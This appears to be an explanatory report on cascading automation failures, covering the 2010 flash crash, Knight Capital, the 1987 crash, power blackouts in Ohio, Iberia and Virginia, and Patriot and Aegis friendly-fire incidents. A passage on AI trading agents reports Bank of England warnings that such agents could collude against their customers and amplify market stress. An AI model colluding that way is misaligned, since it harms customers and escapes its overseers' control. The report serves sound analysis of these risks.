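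Sarao's guilt does not establish how much he contributed to the crash. *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, a legal commentary, treats the two questions separately and quotes the CFTC's expert witness, the economist Terence Hendershott, who concluded that Sarao's program contributed to the order imbalance before the crash. But Sarao cancelled the program's orders at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, about two minutes before the steepest fall began, and he had run it on many other days without a crash. The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that he helped to deter buyers earlier in the afternoon.

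None of the proposed causes was sufficient alone. The manager had sold as many contracts before, Sarao had spoofed before, and the high-frequency traders followed their usual pattern. But the manager's earlier sale was slower and made on a different day, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in outcome was due to speed and how much to market conditions. As at Three Mile Island, the combination mattered more than any one trigger, though in the crash no essential part had broken. CME Group reported that all of its own systems had worked as designed.

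### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Two years later, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes because of a mistake in its own software. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had written new code for its order router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

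A technician installed the new code on only seven of the router's eight servers, and no colleague checked the work. When the market opened, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. That function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that tracked completed trades to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. The old function therefore had a working effector but no sensor, so it kept sending orders.

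While handling 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The engineers then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

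The fault and most of the loss were Knight's. Its orders moved some share prices by more than 10%, but its errors did not make other firms' programs fail in turn, and many of those firms profited by trading against it. The flash crash, by contrast, had no faulty server to switch off. Knight's software followed hand-written instructions and used no learned model. The firm's failures interacted in a way nobody had foreseen, but the SEC found that it lacked basic safeguards, so this was not a normal accident by Perrow's later standard, which requires that everyone tried very hard to be safe.

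### Portfolio insurance, October 1987

A crash of this kind can happen without fast computers. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Many large investors were then using *portfolio insurance*, a formula for limiting losses by selling stock-index futures as share prices fell. The formula works well for one investor, but if many follow it, each sale lowers the price and causes the others to sell more.

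The presidential commission on the crash, led by Nicholas Brady, estimated that investors had insured $60–90 billion of shares in this way. Prices fell by about 10% in the three trading days before the crash. The commission estimated that the formulas required at least $12 billion of sales over those days, but investors sold less than $4 billion. Other traders knew that the rest had still not been sold when the market opened on Monday, and they sold first.

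Computers calculated how much to trade, people often placed the orders, and no learned model was involved. Investors who used portfolio insurance followed the same rule, which made them a monoculture. That cannot be the whole explanation for the crash, because share prices also crashed in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance.

### How far AI agents trade today

Conventional programs have traded without human approval for decades, but an AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, so its owner may not know what rule it is following. Financial firms now use such agents widely, though mostly with limited autonomy. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulators. Among firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support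 decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

These figures cover all kinds of financial work, including tasks that don't involve trading, so at most 2% of the surveyed firms let an agent trade with broad autonomy. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the financial system, judged in November that the use of agents in the system's most important functions was still limited.

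The committee's members are nevertheless more worried than they were. In October 2025 one of them, Jonathan Hall, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to the journalist Les Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In November 2026 Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify swings in prices and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported. The two statements are compatible, since the later one is about what agents could do, not what they have done. Hall had also raised the subject well before either of them, in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*

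Two of Hall's three dangers, larger price swings and vanishing buyers, had already occurred in 2010 with much simpler programs. The third is collusion, in which programs that should compete might learn to cooperate at their customers' expense, even without being instructed to. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control single agents and groups of agents, and that shared technologies and suppliers are tying financial firms more closely together.

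Human traders expect to keep their jobs for now. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), an article in the trade publication Risk.net, they cited the danger of an agent going rogue and the value of personal relationships. They have an obvious interest in that answer, but it agrees with the survey. Because so few agents trade freely, researchers have no real crash caused by them to study and rely on simulated markets. In one such project, called Logos, the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are testing AI agents as portfolio managers.

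## Why do faults cascade through power grids?

In the flash crash of 2010, trading firms protected themselves by withdrawing from the market, and together they left it without buyers. Equipment on an electricity grid also protects itself by disconnecting. A *protective relay* measures the voltage, current or frequency at one point. When the reading crosses a set limit, the relay "trips" the line or generator it protects, disconnecting it by opening a switch called a breaker. The relay combines a sensor with a decision node, the breaker is its effector, and the whole sequence can take less than a tenth of a second. Owners tend to prefer relays that trip early, because a needless disconnection costs much less than a burnt-out generator. But when a line disconnects, its current moves at once to other lines, and when a generator disconnects, the others have to make up the supply. A cautious setting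 for one device can therefore push other devices past their limits.

### North America, 14 August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread across eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Parts of the United States had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its start to northern Ohio, where control room operators at the utility FirstEnergy did not realise that their alarms had failed.

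Soon after 14:14, the alarm program stalled while processing a single event. New measurements piled up behind that event until they overflowed the program's memory. FirstEnergy had no alarm to report that the program had failed, so the operators just stopped getting alarms, as they would if the grid were running normally. The rest of the system was still collecting correct measurements, and the operators could have checked them screen by screen if they had known they needed to.

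When the main server failed at 14:41, the software moved all its programs, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The servers paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working again, so they did not learn that the alarms were still down. A neighbouring utility had already phoned at 14:32 about a line that had tripped and reconnected, but FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm to match the report and dismissed it. The operators did not begin to think that their grid was in trouble until about 15:42. By then they had lost three major lines, and a fourth followed.

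| Time | Line | Load when it tripped, as a share of its emergency rating | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | Contact with a tree |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | Contact with a tree |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% | Contact with a tree |
| 16:05 | Sammis–Star | about 120% | Relay responded to an overload as if it were a short circuit |

The first three lines to fail were all operating within their limits, but FirstEnergy had let trees grow into the space that should have been clear beneath them. The three failures shared this cause, but they were also the start of a cascade. Each lost line pushed more current through the rest, and a line that carries more current heats up and sags closer to the trees.

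Grid operators normally try to keep a grid able to survive the loss of any one component. FirstEnergy's grid no longer met that standard after 15:05, and the company ran no calculation that would have revealed this. Some of the power the three lines had carried moved to smaller lines and overloaded them. Sixteen of these smaller lines eventually failed, many after sagging onto something below.

Sammis–Star failed for a different reason. Its relay checked for short circuits by dividing voltage by current. A short circuit makes the voltage drop and the current surge, so the ratio falls, and it falls furthest when the fault is close. Relays of this type cover three zones. Zone 1 is most of the line, and a fault there trips the breaker at once. Zone 2 extends slightly past the end of the line and has a short delay. Zone 3 extends well beyond the line and has a longer delay, as a backup in case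 another relay or breaker fails. Because zone 3 must detect distant faults, it responds to a ratio that is only moderately low.

Shortly before Sammis–Star tripped, the voltage at one end was 90.8% of normal and the current was 120% of the line's rating. The ratio of voltage to current was therefore about 76% of its value at full load and normal voltage. The line had no short circuit, but the ratio was low enough for the relay's zone 3 setting to trip it, as designed. The control rooms also used different emergency limits for the line, and FirstEnergy's was about 22% higher than its neighbours'.

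Losing Sammis–Star cut the high-voltage route from southeast Ohio into the north of the state. Current surged onto other lines, and relays with zone 3 settings, or zone 2 settings that worked like them, tripped many of those lines. The worst of the cascade took about three minutes. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had disconnected. The relays were a second common cause and made the cascade faster, because those on many lines gave similar readings for an overload and a distant fault.

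The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped could have averted the wider blackout. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 MW of demand in the area the blackout eventually affected. FirstEnergy had no equipment to cut demand automatically, and its operators did not try to do it manually. The alarm program and the relays were conventional automation and used no learned model.

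### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls this the most severe blackout in Europe in more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains the findings for non-specialists.

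Voltage depends on *reactive power*, energy that alternating current moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. A long power line supplies a fairly steady amount, but the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. Suppose a line supplies 100 units and absorbs 100 at its usual current. If the current halves, the line still supplies about 100 but absorbs only 25, and the surplus of about 75 raises the voltage. Reactive power doesn't travel well over long distances, so operators have to control voltage locally.

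About half an hour before the blackout, voltage and power flows on the Iberian grid began to swing. The first oscillation started at 12:03 and lasted about five minutes, with a full swing every 1.6 seconds. Bialek attributes it to the controls of one renewable power plant, which the official reports do not name. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, Iberian generators swung against those in eastern Europe roughly every five seconds, a pattern engineers already knew well.

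The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, used standard remedies, and the oscillations died down. It reconnected ten lines, which spread the current over more paths, and reduced exports to France, which lowered the current across Spain. It also disconnected some *reactors*, coils that absorb reactive power. All of these steps raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range.

From 12:32:00, large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW within 48 seconds, and smaller ones totalling more than 200 MW tripped for reasons investigators have not established. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped because of high voltage, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected in the province of Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW in five provinces about a second later.

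Each plant that disconnected made the next disconnection more likely. The plants had been absorbing reactive power and their output had been loading the lines, so the voltage rose when they disconnected, and the higher voltage tripped more plants. After 12:33:18 the voltage rose sharply across the south. The loss of generation lowered the frequency, and the Iberian grid fell out of synchronism with the rest of Europe. Relays cut the alternating-current lines to France at 12:33:21, which kept the disturbance from spreading north. The collapse took less than a minute and a half. Full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

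#### Why the defences failed

The automatic defence meant to stop a collapse responded to falling frequency, but in this collapse the voltage was rising. The defence disconnects customers when the frequency drops, since low frequency usually means that demand exceeds supply. In Spain, this removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power and lightened the load on the lines, which pushed the voltage even higher. According to Bialek, later analysis found that the blackout would have happened even without these disconnections. Red Eléctrica (2025) reported that its defence systems had worked as planned but could not isolate an incident of this nature.

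Connecting more reactors could have lowered the voltage, but Spanish operators had to connect them by hand. At 12:32 they had connected about 58% of the reactor capacity and had no time to connect the rest. In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically.

Power stations also did too little to hold the voltage down. Only ten conventional stations were providing flexible voltage control, fewer than usual because of a fire at one plant. Some of them absorbed less than three-quarters of the reactive power that Red Eléctrica requested, and Spain had no financial penalty for falling short. Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. In Portugal, where wind and solar plants above 1 MW have to help control the voltage, the grid had no voltage trouble until the Spanish collapse reached it.

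Many relays also tripped when they should not have. Spanish rules allowed the main grid to run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, which left little margin between permitted and dangerous voltages. Plants were supposed to stay connected below 435 kV, and the main grid was below that level during every disconnection before 12:33:18. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, at least ten trips broke the applicable rules, and some relays measured the voltage away from the point where the plant joined the grid.

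The fixed ratio and the badly chosen relay settings were common causes, because they gave many plants the same weakness before anything went wrong. The failure cascaded because each disconnection raised the voltage for the remaining plants. Removing either the shared weakness or the link between the plants could have limited the damage. For example, if wind and solar plants had absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose, each plant would have damped the disturbance while it stayed connected.

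Part of this reconstruction rests on inference. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the investigators acknowledging that some plant owners had no recordings of why their equipment tripped. Many events were too close together, and the clocks too poorly synchronised, to establish their exact order. The investigators could not find the cause of most of the trips in the final one-second stage before the voltage soared. As with the line outages that Dobson and colleagues studied, close timing doesn't prove that one failure caused another. But the physical mechanism is well understood, and the measured voltage rose as generation losses increased.

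It is still not settled who was to blame. In April 2026 Spain's competition regulator began investigating Red Eléctrica and several large power companies, and by August it had not announced results. Bialek argues that Spain added wind and solar power faster than it changed the way it ran the grid, though he doesn't blame renewable energy itself. These plants connect through *inverters*, electronic devices whose behaviour depends on software, and engineers still do not fully understand how thousands of them interact. This is interactive complexity without AI, since none of the causes that ENTSO-E lists involves a learned model.

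Ohio's grid failed in 2003 after it had stopped meeting the standard that a grid must be able to survive the loss of any one component. Calculations that grid operators shared on the morning of Spain's collapse showed that its grid met this standard. The standard gives much less protection against dozens of plants disconnecting for the same reason than against a single failure.

### Data centres in Northern Virginia, 2024–2026

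The equipment that disconnected in Northern Virginia was using power, whereas in Spain it was mostly supplying it. A data centre has batteries and generators that take over when the grid voltage dips, so its computers keep running. The switch to batteries takes a fraction of a second and has little effect on the owner. But the grid suddenly has more generation than demand, which raises the frequency, and less current in its lines, which raises the voltage.

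#### The precedent of July 2024

On the evening of 10 July 2024, part of the lightning protection on a 230 kV line failed and caused a permanent short circuit. Most faults on overhead lines are brief, so breakers usually reconnect a line automatically to see whether the fault has gone. On this line, equipment at each end tried three times. The *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports six voltage dips in 82 seconds. The original fault caused one and the reconnection attempts caused five, because the first attempts at the two ends coincided. The dips cut the voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal, but none lasted longer than 66 milliseconds.

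About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand disappeared from the grid without the utility's equipment disconnecting any of it. Most of the loss, about 1,260 MW, came at the third voltage dip, because many data centres had equipment that counted dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, this equipment switched the building to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came less than 16 seconds after the first. If there had been a full minute's wait before the second attempt to reconnect the line, the count would not have reached three at that point.

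Both designs were reasonable. Trying a line again restores power quickly after a lightning strike or a fallen branch, and repeated dips can be a sign of worse to come. But the utility and the data centres had not coordinated the utility's timers with the data centres' counters, so together these settings disconnected more than a gigawatt for hours. A similar event on 17 February 2025 also removed about 1,500 MW.

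#### 22 July 2026

At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled free from its fitting on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the grid operator's timeline and preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. Dominion traced the failure to overheating, apparently caused by badly tightened bolts. The relays cleared the fault within two to three cycles of the alternating current (about a twentieth of a second at most), both initially and each time the line reconnected.

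Data centres dropped 2,970 MW of demand in a first wave. The voltage rose, and a second wave of 1,099 MW followed about a minute later. The total load of PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. This net drop of 3,779 MW is smaller than the two waves combined, so their sum is not a good measure of the loss. Load in Dominion's own area fell by 3,869 MW. The timelines also need reconciling, since PJM recorded the 96,205 MW figure almost a minute before the time Dominion gives for the second wave.

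The first wave was mostly a common-cause failure. One line fault lowered the voltage for many data centres at once, and similar equipment in all of them responded the same way. The second wave was a cascade, because the voltage rose when the first group disconnected, and the high voltage caused the second group to disconnect. In branching-process terms, each megawatt in the first wave led to about 0.37 MW in the second. That ratio may overstate the effect of the high voltage, because the line had also reconnected to the fault twice in the 15 seconds before the second wave, causing further voltage dips.

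This cascade stopped early. Equipment that had been raising the voltage disconnected automatically, nearby generators absorbed reactive power, and operators switched in reactors within about three minutes. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned to the grid within half an hour. In Spain, too little of the equipment raising the voltage disconnected automatically, generators absorbed too little reactive power, and the grid collapsed too quickly for operators to switch in reactors.

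PJM and the data-centre industry disagree about what went wrong. PJM reported that Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said the data centres were "too sensitive" and disconnected too early. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the main problem in 2024 was poor coordination between two sets of protective equipment. Companies had also copied designs from site to site, so their buildings tripped together. Savalia works for a large data-centre owner, but the 2024 figures support his argument, since most of the loss came from the counters. The same mechanism may have operated in 2026, when Dominion recorded the first wave 24 seconds after the initial fault, by which time the line had already tried to reconnect three times.

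### Ride-through rules

*Ride-through* is the ability of equipment to stay connected to the grid during a brief disturbance. Regulators first had to address a lack of ride-through in wind and solar plants, whose inverters often disconnected during minor faults. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for such plants in 2019. Ride-through rules have mostly focused on low voltage, as Bialek notes, but high voltage caused both the Spanish cascade and Virginia's second wave.

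Of the regions covered here, Texas was the first to act on data centres. Its ride-through requirements for large computing loads took effect on 1 August 2026. They cover voltage and frequency, and also regulate how the loads return, because thousands of megawatts coming back at once could cause a second disturbance. According to Henry's *Large Load Risk* (2026), a draft NERC paper recommends the Texas rules as a baseline for the rest of the continent.

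National rules will take longer. On 16 July 2026, six days before the Virginia event, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit its first standards for computing loads by the end of the year. They will cover matters such as connection requirements and the data owners must supply for grid simulations, but they will not set a minimum level of ride-through. PJM expects that requirement to come in 2027. Until then, most data centres outside Texas have no national standard requiring them to stay connected during a short voltage dip.

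Ride-through exposes a building's equipment to disturbances that its owner would rather keep out. Power Magazine acknowledges that some existing data centres cannot do it without new hardware or software. Owners also have little financial reason to volunteer, because a data centre that switches to batteries avoids nearly all of its own risk, while the sudden loss of demand affects generators and other customers. A binding rule is therefore more promising than voluntary guidance, provided that it also covers repeated dips and high voltage. Testing equipment against only one short dip would miss the counters that caused most of the disruption in 2024.

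### The role of AI

The data centres' switching equipment used conventional protection logic with fixed voltage limits, timers and counters, not a learned model, to disconnect from the grid. AI matters here mainly because its growth is making data centres larger and more numerous, which increases demand. The two biggest clusters in Northern Virginia can already draw up to about 4,200 MW and 2,200 MW. If they keep growing with the same protective settings, a single line fault will remove more demand at once.

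Learned models have a smaller role in running the grid itself. Operators use them to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants, and people or conventional programs then decide what to switch. Researchers have also trained AI programs to make the switching decisions, notably in Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions organised by the French grid operator RTE. Those programs could reconnect lines, reroute power through substations and change generator output, but only on a simulated grid.

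## Why do air defence systems shoot down friendly aircraft?

An air defence battery that fires when it should not can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, an error known as friendly fire or *fratricide*. Holding fire is also dangerous, because a real missile may arrive within minutes, so armed forces have automated many of the steps between detecting an object and firing at it. The best-documented failures involved the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg*, which shot down an American jet in 2024.

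### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The radar follows an object and records its position and movement as a *track*. Software then classifies the track by comparing it with criteria for different kinds of aircraft and missile.

The battery also sends the object a coded radio query, which a transponder on friendly aircraft answers automatically. This system is called *identification friend or foe* (IFF). Coalition aircraft over Iraq in 2003 used several forms of IFF, including the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. A correct answer is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or switched off, or the battery may lack the right codes.

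The last step is the decision to fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes for the Patriot missile system. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator who hesitates therefore prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but allows one in automatic mode. In either mode, the crew can abort a missile in flight.

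The Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. Early studies found that its software could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. According to Hawley, the Army came home overconfident. In a 1992 paper, he warned about the risks of relying on automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

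### The Tornado, March 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They got no answer to their identification friend or foe (IFF) query and fired, killing both airmen.

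The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the eight contributory factors that the British inquiry found. One was the software's very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which engineers had based on the many such missiles available worldwide rather than on those Iraq was known to have. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the software analysed speed, range, altitude and angle of descent. A routine descent towards an airfield met the criteria. If the crew had waited to fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The criteria were hand-written rules and involved no learned model.

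The Tornado's transponder had also failed, most likely because it lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any query during the mission. The battery could not try Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely, although a complete power failure would presumably have disabled Mode 1 too. The software also counted the lack of a response as one sign of a missile, so the missile classification and the missing response were not independent reasons to fire.

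The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider picture that might have shown them a returning aircraft. Planners had written the return routes without considering the Patriots' positions. They had a procedure for aircraft with a broken transponder, but it was useless to aircrew who did not know theirs had failed.

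The rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence, and the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crews had little practice recognising false alarms.

US investigators emphasised the transponder, concluding that its failure led to the misidentification and that the crew had followed the rules (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The Ministry of Defence agrees that a Mode 4 response would have prevented the launch. But some transponders will always fail in a large air campaign, so the longer British list is a better guide to prevention. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough alone to cause the loss. That goes too far, because an aircraft with a working transponder would have survived the same automation.

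### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, with this precaution in place, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

There are two accounts of how this happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official summary from US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile, and judged that the missile was heading towards it. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the command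 centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain why the jet was mistaken for a missile, which flies much faster.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false track on the radar, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile where the track had led it, and its seeker picked up the F/A-18 instead.

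The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. If Central Command's summary is right, people made a wrong decision based on false confirmation. If Hawley is right, the precaution introduced after the first accident contributed to the second by turning an order to prepare into an order to shoot. The accounts also seem to differ on punishment, although both may be correct. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, while a Central Command spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

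The two batteries' agreement was weak evidence of a missile because they used the same kind of radar and software, so interference could have misled both at once. The first battery's report may also have influenced how others read the second. The Tornado's crew died partly because a battery had too little contact with other units. In this case the units were in contact, but sharing reports over the link made an error common to both batteries more convincing.

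US Patriot units had 11 engagements in the war, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Nine were successful engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two, or 18%, were against the Tornado and the F/A-18. Eleven engagements are too few to estimate how often Patriots would hit friendly aircraft in another war.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriots shot down two of these aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. Despite this low rate, friendly aircraft made up a large part of the Patriots' engagements, because the Patriots had only nine missiles to shoot at. At ten times the rate, they would have shot at about twice as many friendly aircraft as missiles.

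The Defense Science Board concluded that the largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It also found that Mode 4 had performed very badly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. A US aircraft also fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

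### Vigilance, trust and training

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading records, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train and operate.

The team found that Patriot developers had automated every function they could and left operators to watch the rest. People do this job badly because they lose concentration when nothing unusual happens for hours. When something does happen, they respond slowly because they have lost track of the situation. To stop a wrong launch, an operator had to notice the problem, work out what the object was and overrule the computer within about a minute.

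Crews also trusted the software more than its record justified. Hawley attributes this *automation bias* mainly to the Army, which had taught crews to trust the software. The Army's board of inquiry criticised a "blind faith in technology" among Patriot developers and users.

Training made it harder for crews to question the computer. The board found that the training relied on rote drills instead of critical thinking. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills needed to track all aircraft. According to Hawley, the Army had also shortened training and staffed its crews with less experienced people after the 1991 war. He concludes that a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon "de facto" fully automated, even when someone is at the controls.

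Hawley's evidence comes from reviewing two accidents, not from an experiment that compared better-trained crews with worse-trained ones. He had been predicting trouble for a decade and had an interest in being proved right. But the 1992 paper did predict the trouble before it happened, and the Defense Science Board separately called for more operator control. Hawley admits that research like his is good at predicting what kinds of error will occur, but not when or how many. He regards the shootdowns as normal accidents in Perrow's sense, whereas *Machine Failing* blames the way the military buys and develops software.

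#### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18's loss, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This reduced the danger to aircraft but largely disabled the defence against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to request permission. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more of them. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

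The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly approve each engagement. It serves the same purpose as putting the launchers on standby, without the drawbacks. The Army also increased oversight of decisions to fire, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught crews to question the software's classifications. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

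Training and staffing improved less. By 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened the courses, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred during tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the test script. A crew that trusts the automation too little could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles, so Hawley does not conclude that operators should make every decision themselves.

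### USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser *Gettysburg* was protecting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had just attacked the carrier group with drones and anti-ship missiles. *Gettysburg* misidentified two returning F/A-18 Super Hornets as anti-ship missiles and fired at both within about a minute. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

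The cruiser used Aegis, a highly automated system that combines sensor data and controls weapons, but the captain decided to shoot. Published accounts of the Navy's investigation do not mention a learned model. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes equipment faults and human failures at several points in the chain, and The Washington Times (2025) adds that the operators had just changed shifts.

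| Link in the chain | Equipment fault | Failure of training or coordination |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | The ship's system failed intermittently, leaving replies missing or out of date. | The new shift did not know about the fault. |
| Link 16, the network that shares aircraft positions | It had frequent outages, including one of about three hours that evening. | The crew wrongly believed it was working properly. |
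| Radar | A surveillance aircraft overhead had radar problems. | None reported |
| Planning | None reported | *Gettysburg* took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen, and the air defence briefing did not reach every unit. |
| Stopping fire | None reported | Operators ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. |

The cruiser had also cut back its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. Its crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown".

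Two of the human failures in the table concern faulty equipment. An operator who knows that the IFF is broken can doubt an "unknown" result and look for other evidence, but one who thinks it works will take the lack of a reply seriously. The fault may also have removed the last safeguard before launch. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog post, describes an automatic check that blocks the missile if the target gives a valid reply in Mode 5, a newer encrypted form of IFF. If that is correct, a fault that kept replies from getting through could both make a friendly jet look unknown and prevent the check from blocking the launch.

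*Gettysburg* was severely short of joint practice, having spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. After someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The ship had already launched both missiles when the call came, so a prompt order would mainly have guarded against further shots.

The investigators held the captain responsible because the information available to him, taken as a whole, did not justify firing. But they also found that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), names only human causes: too little joint training, too little cohesion, and a crew that did not challenge its captain forcefully enough. It omits the IFF problem, an important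 factor that a Navy official told reporters affected ships across the fleet. Since the incident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis and started 15 training initiatives.

### Friendly fire in the Iran war

Two incidents in the US war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, help to check how much of the problem is due to automation.

On 2 March, friendly fire brought down three US Air Force F-15Es over Kuwait, but all six crew members survived. Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean missiles fired from the ground or from an aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported the next day that people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival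 suggested a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind.

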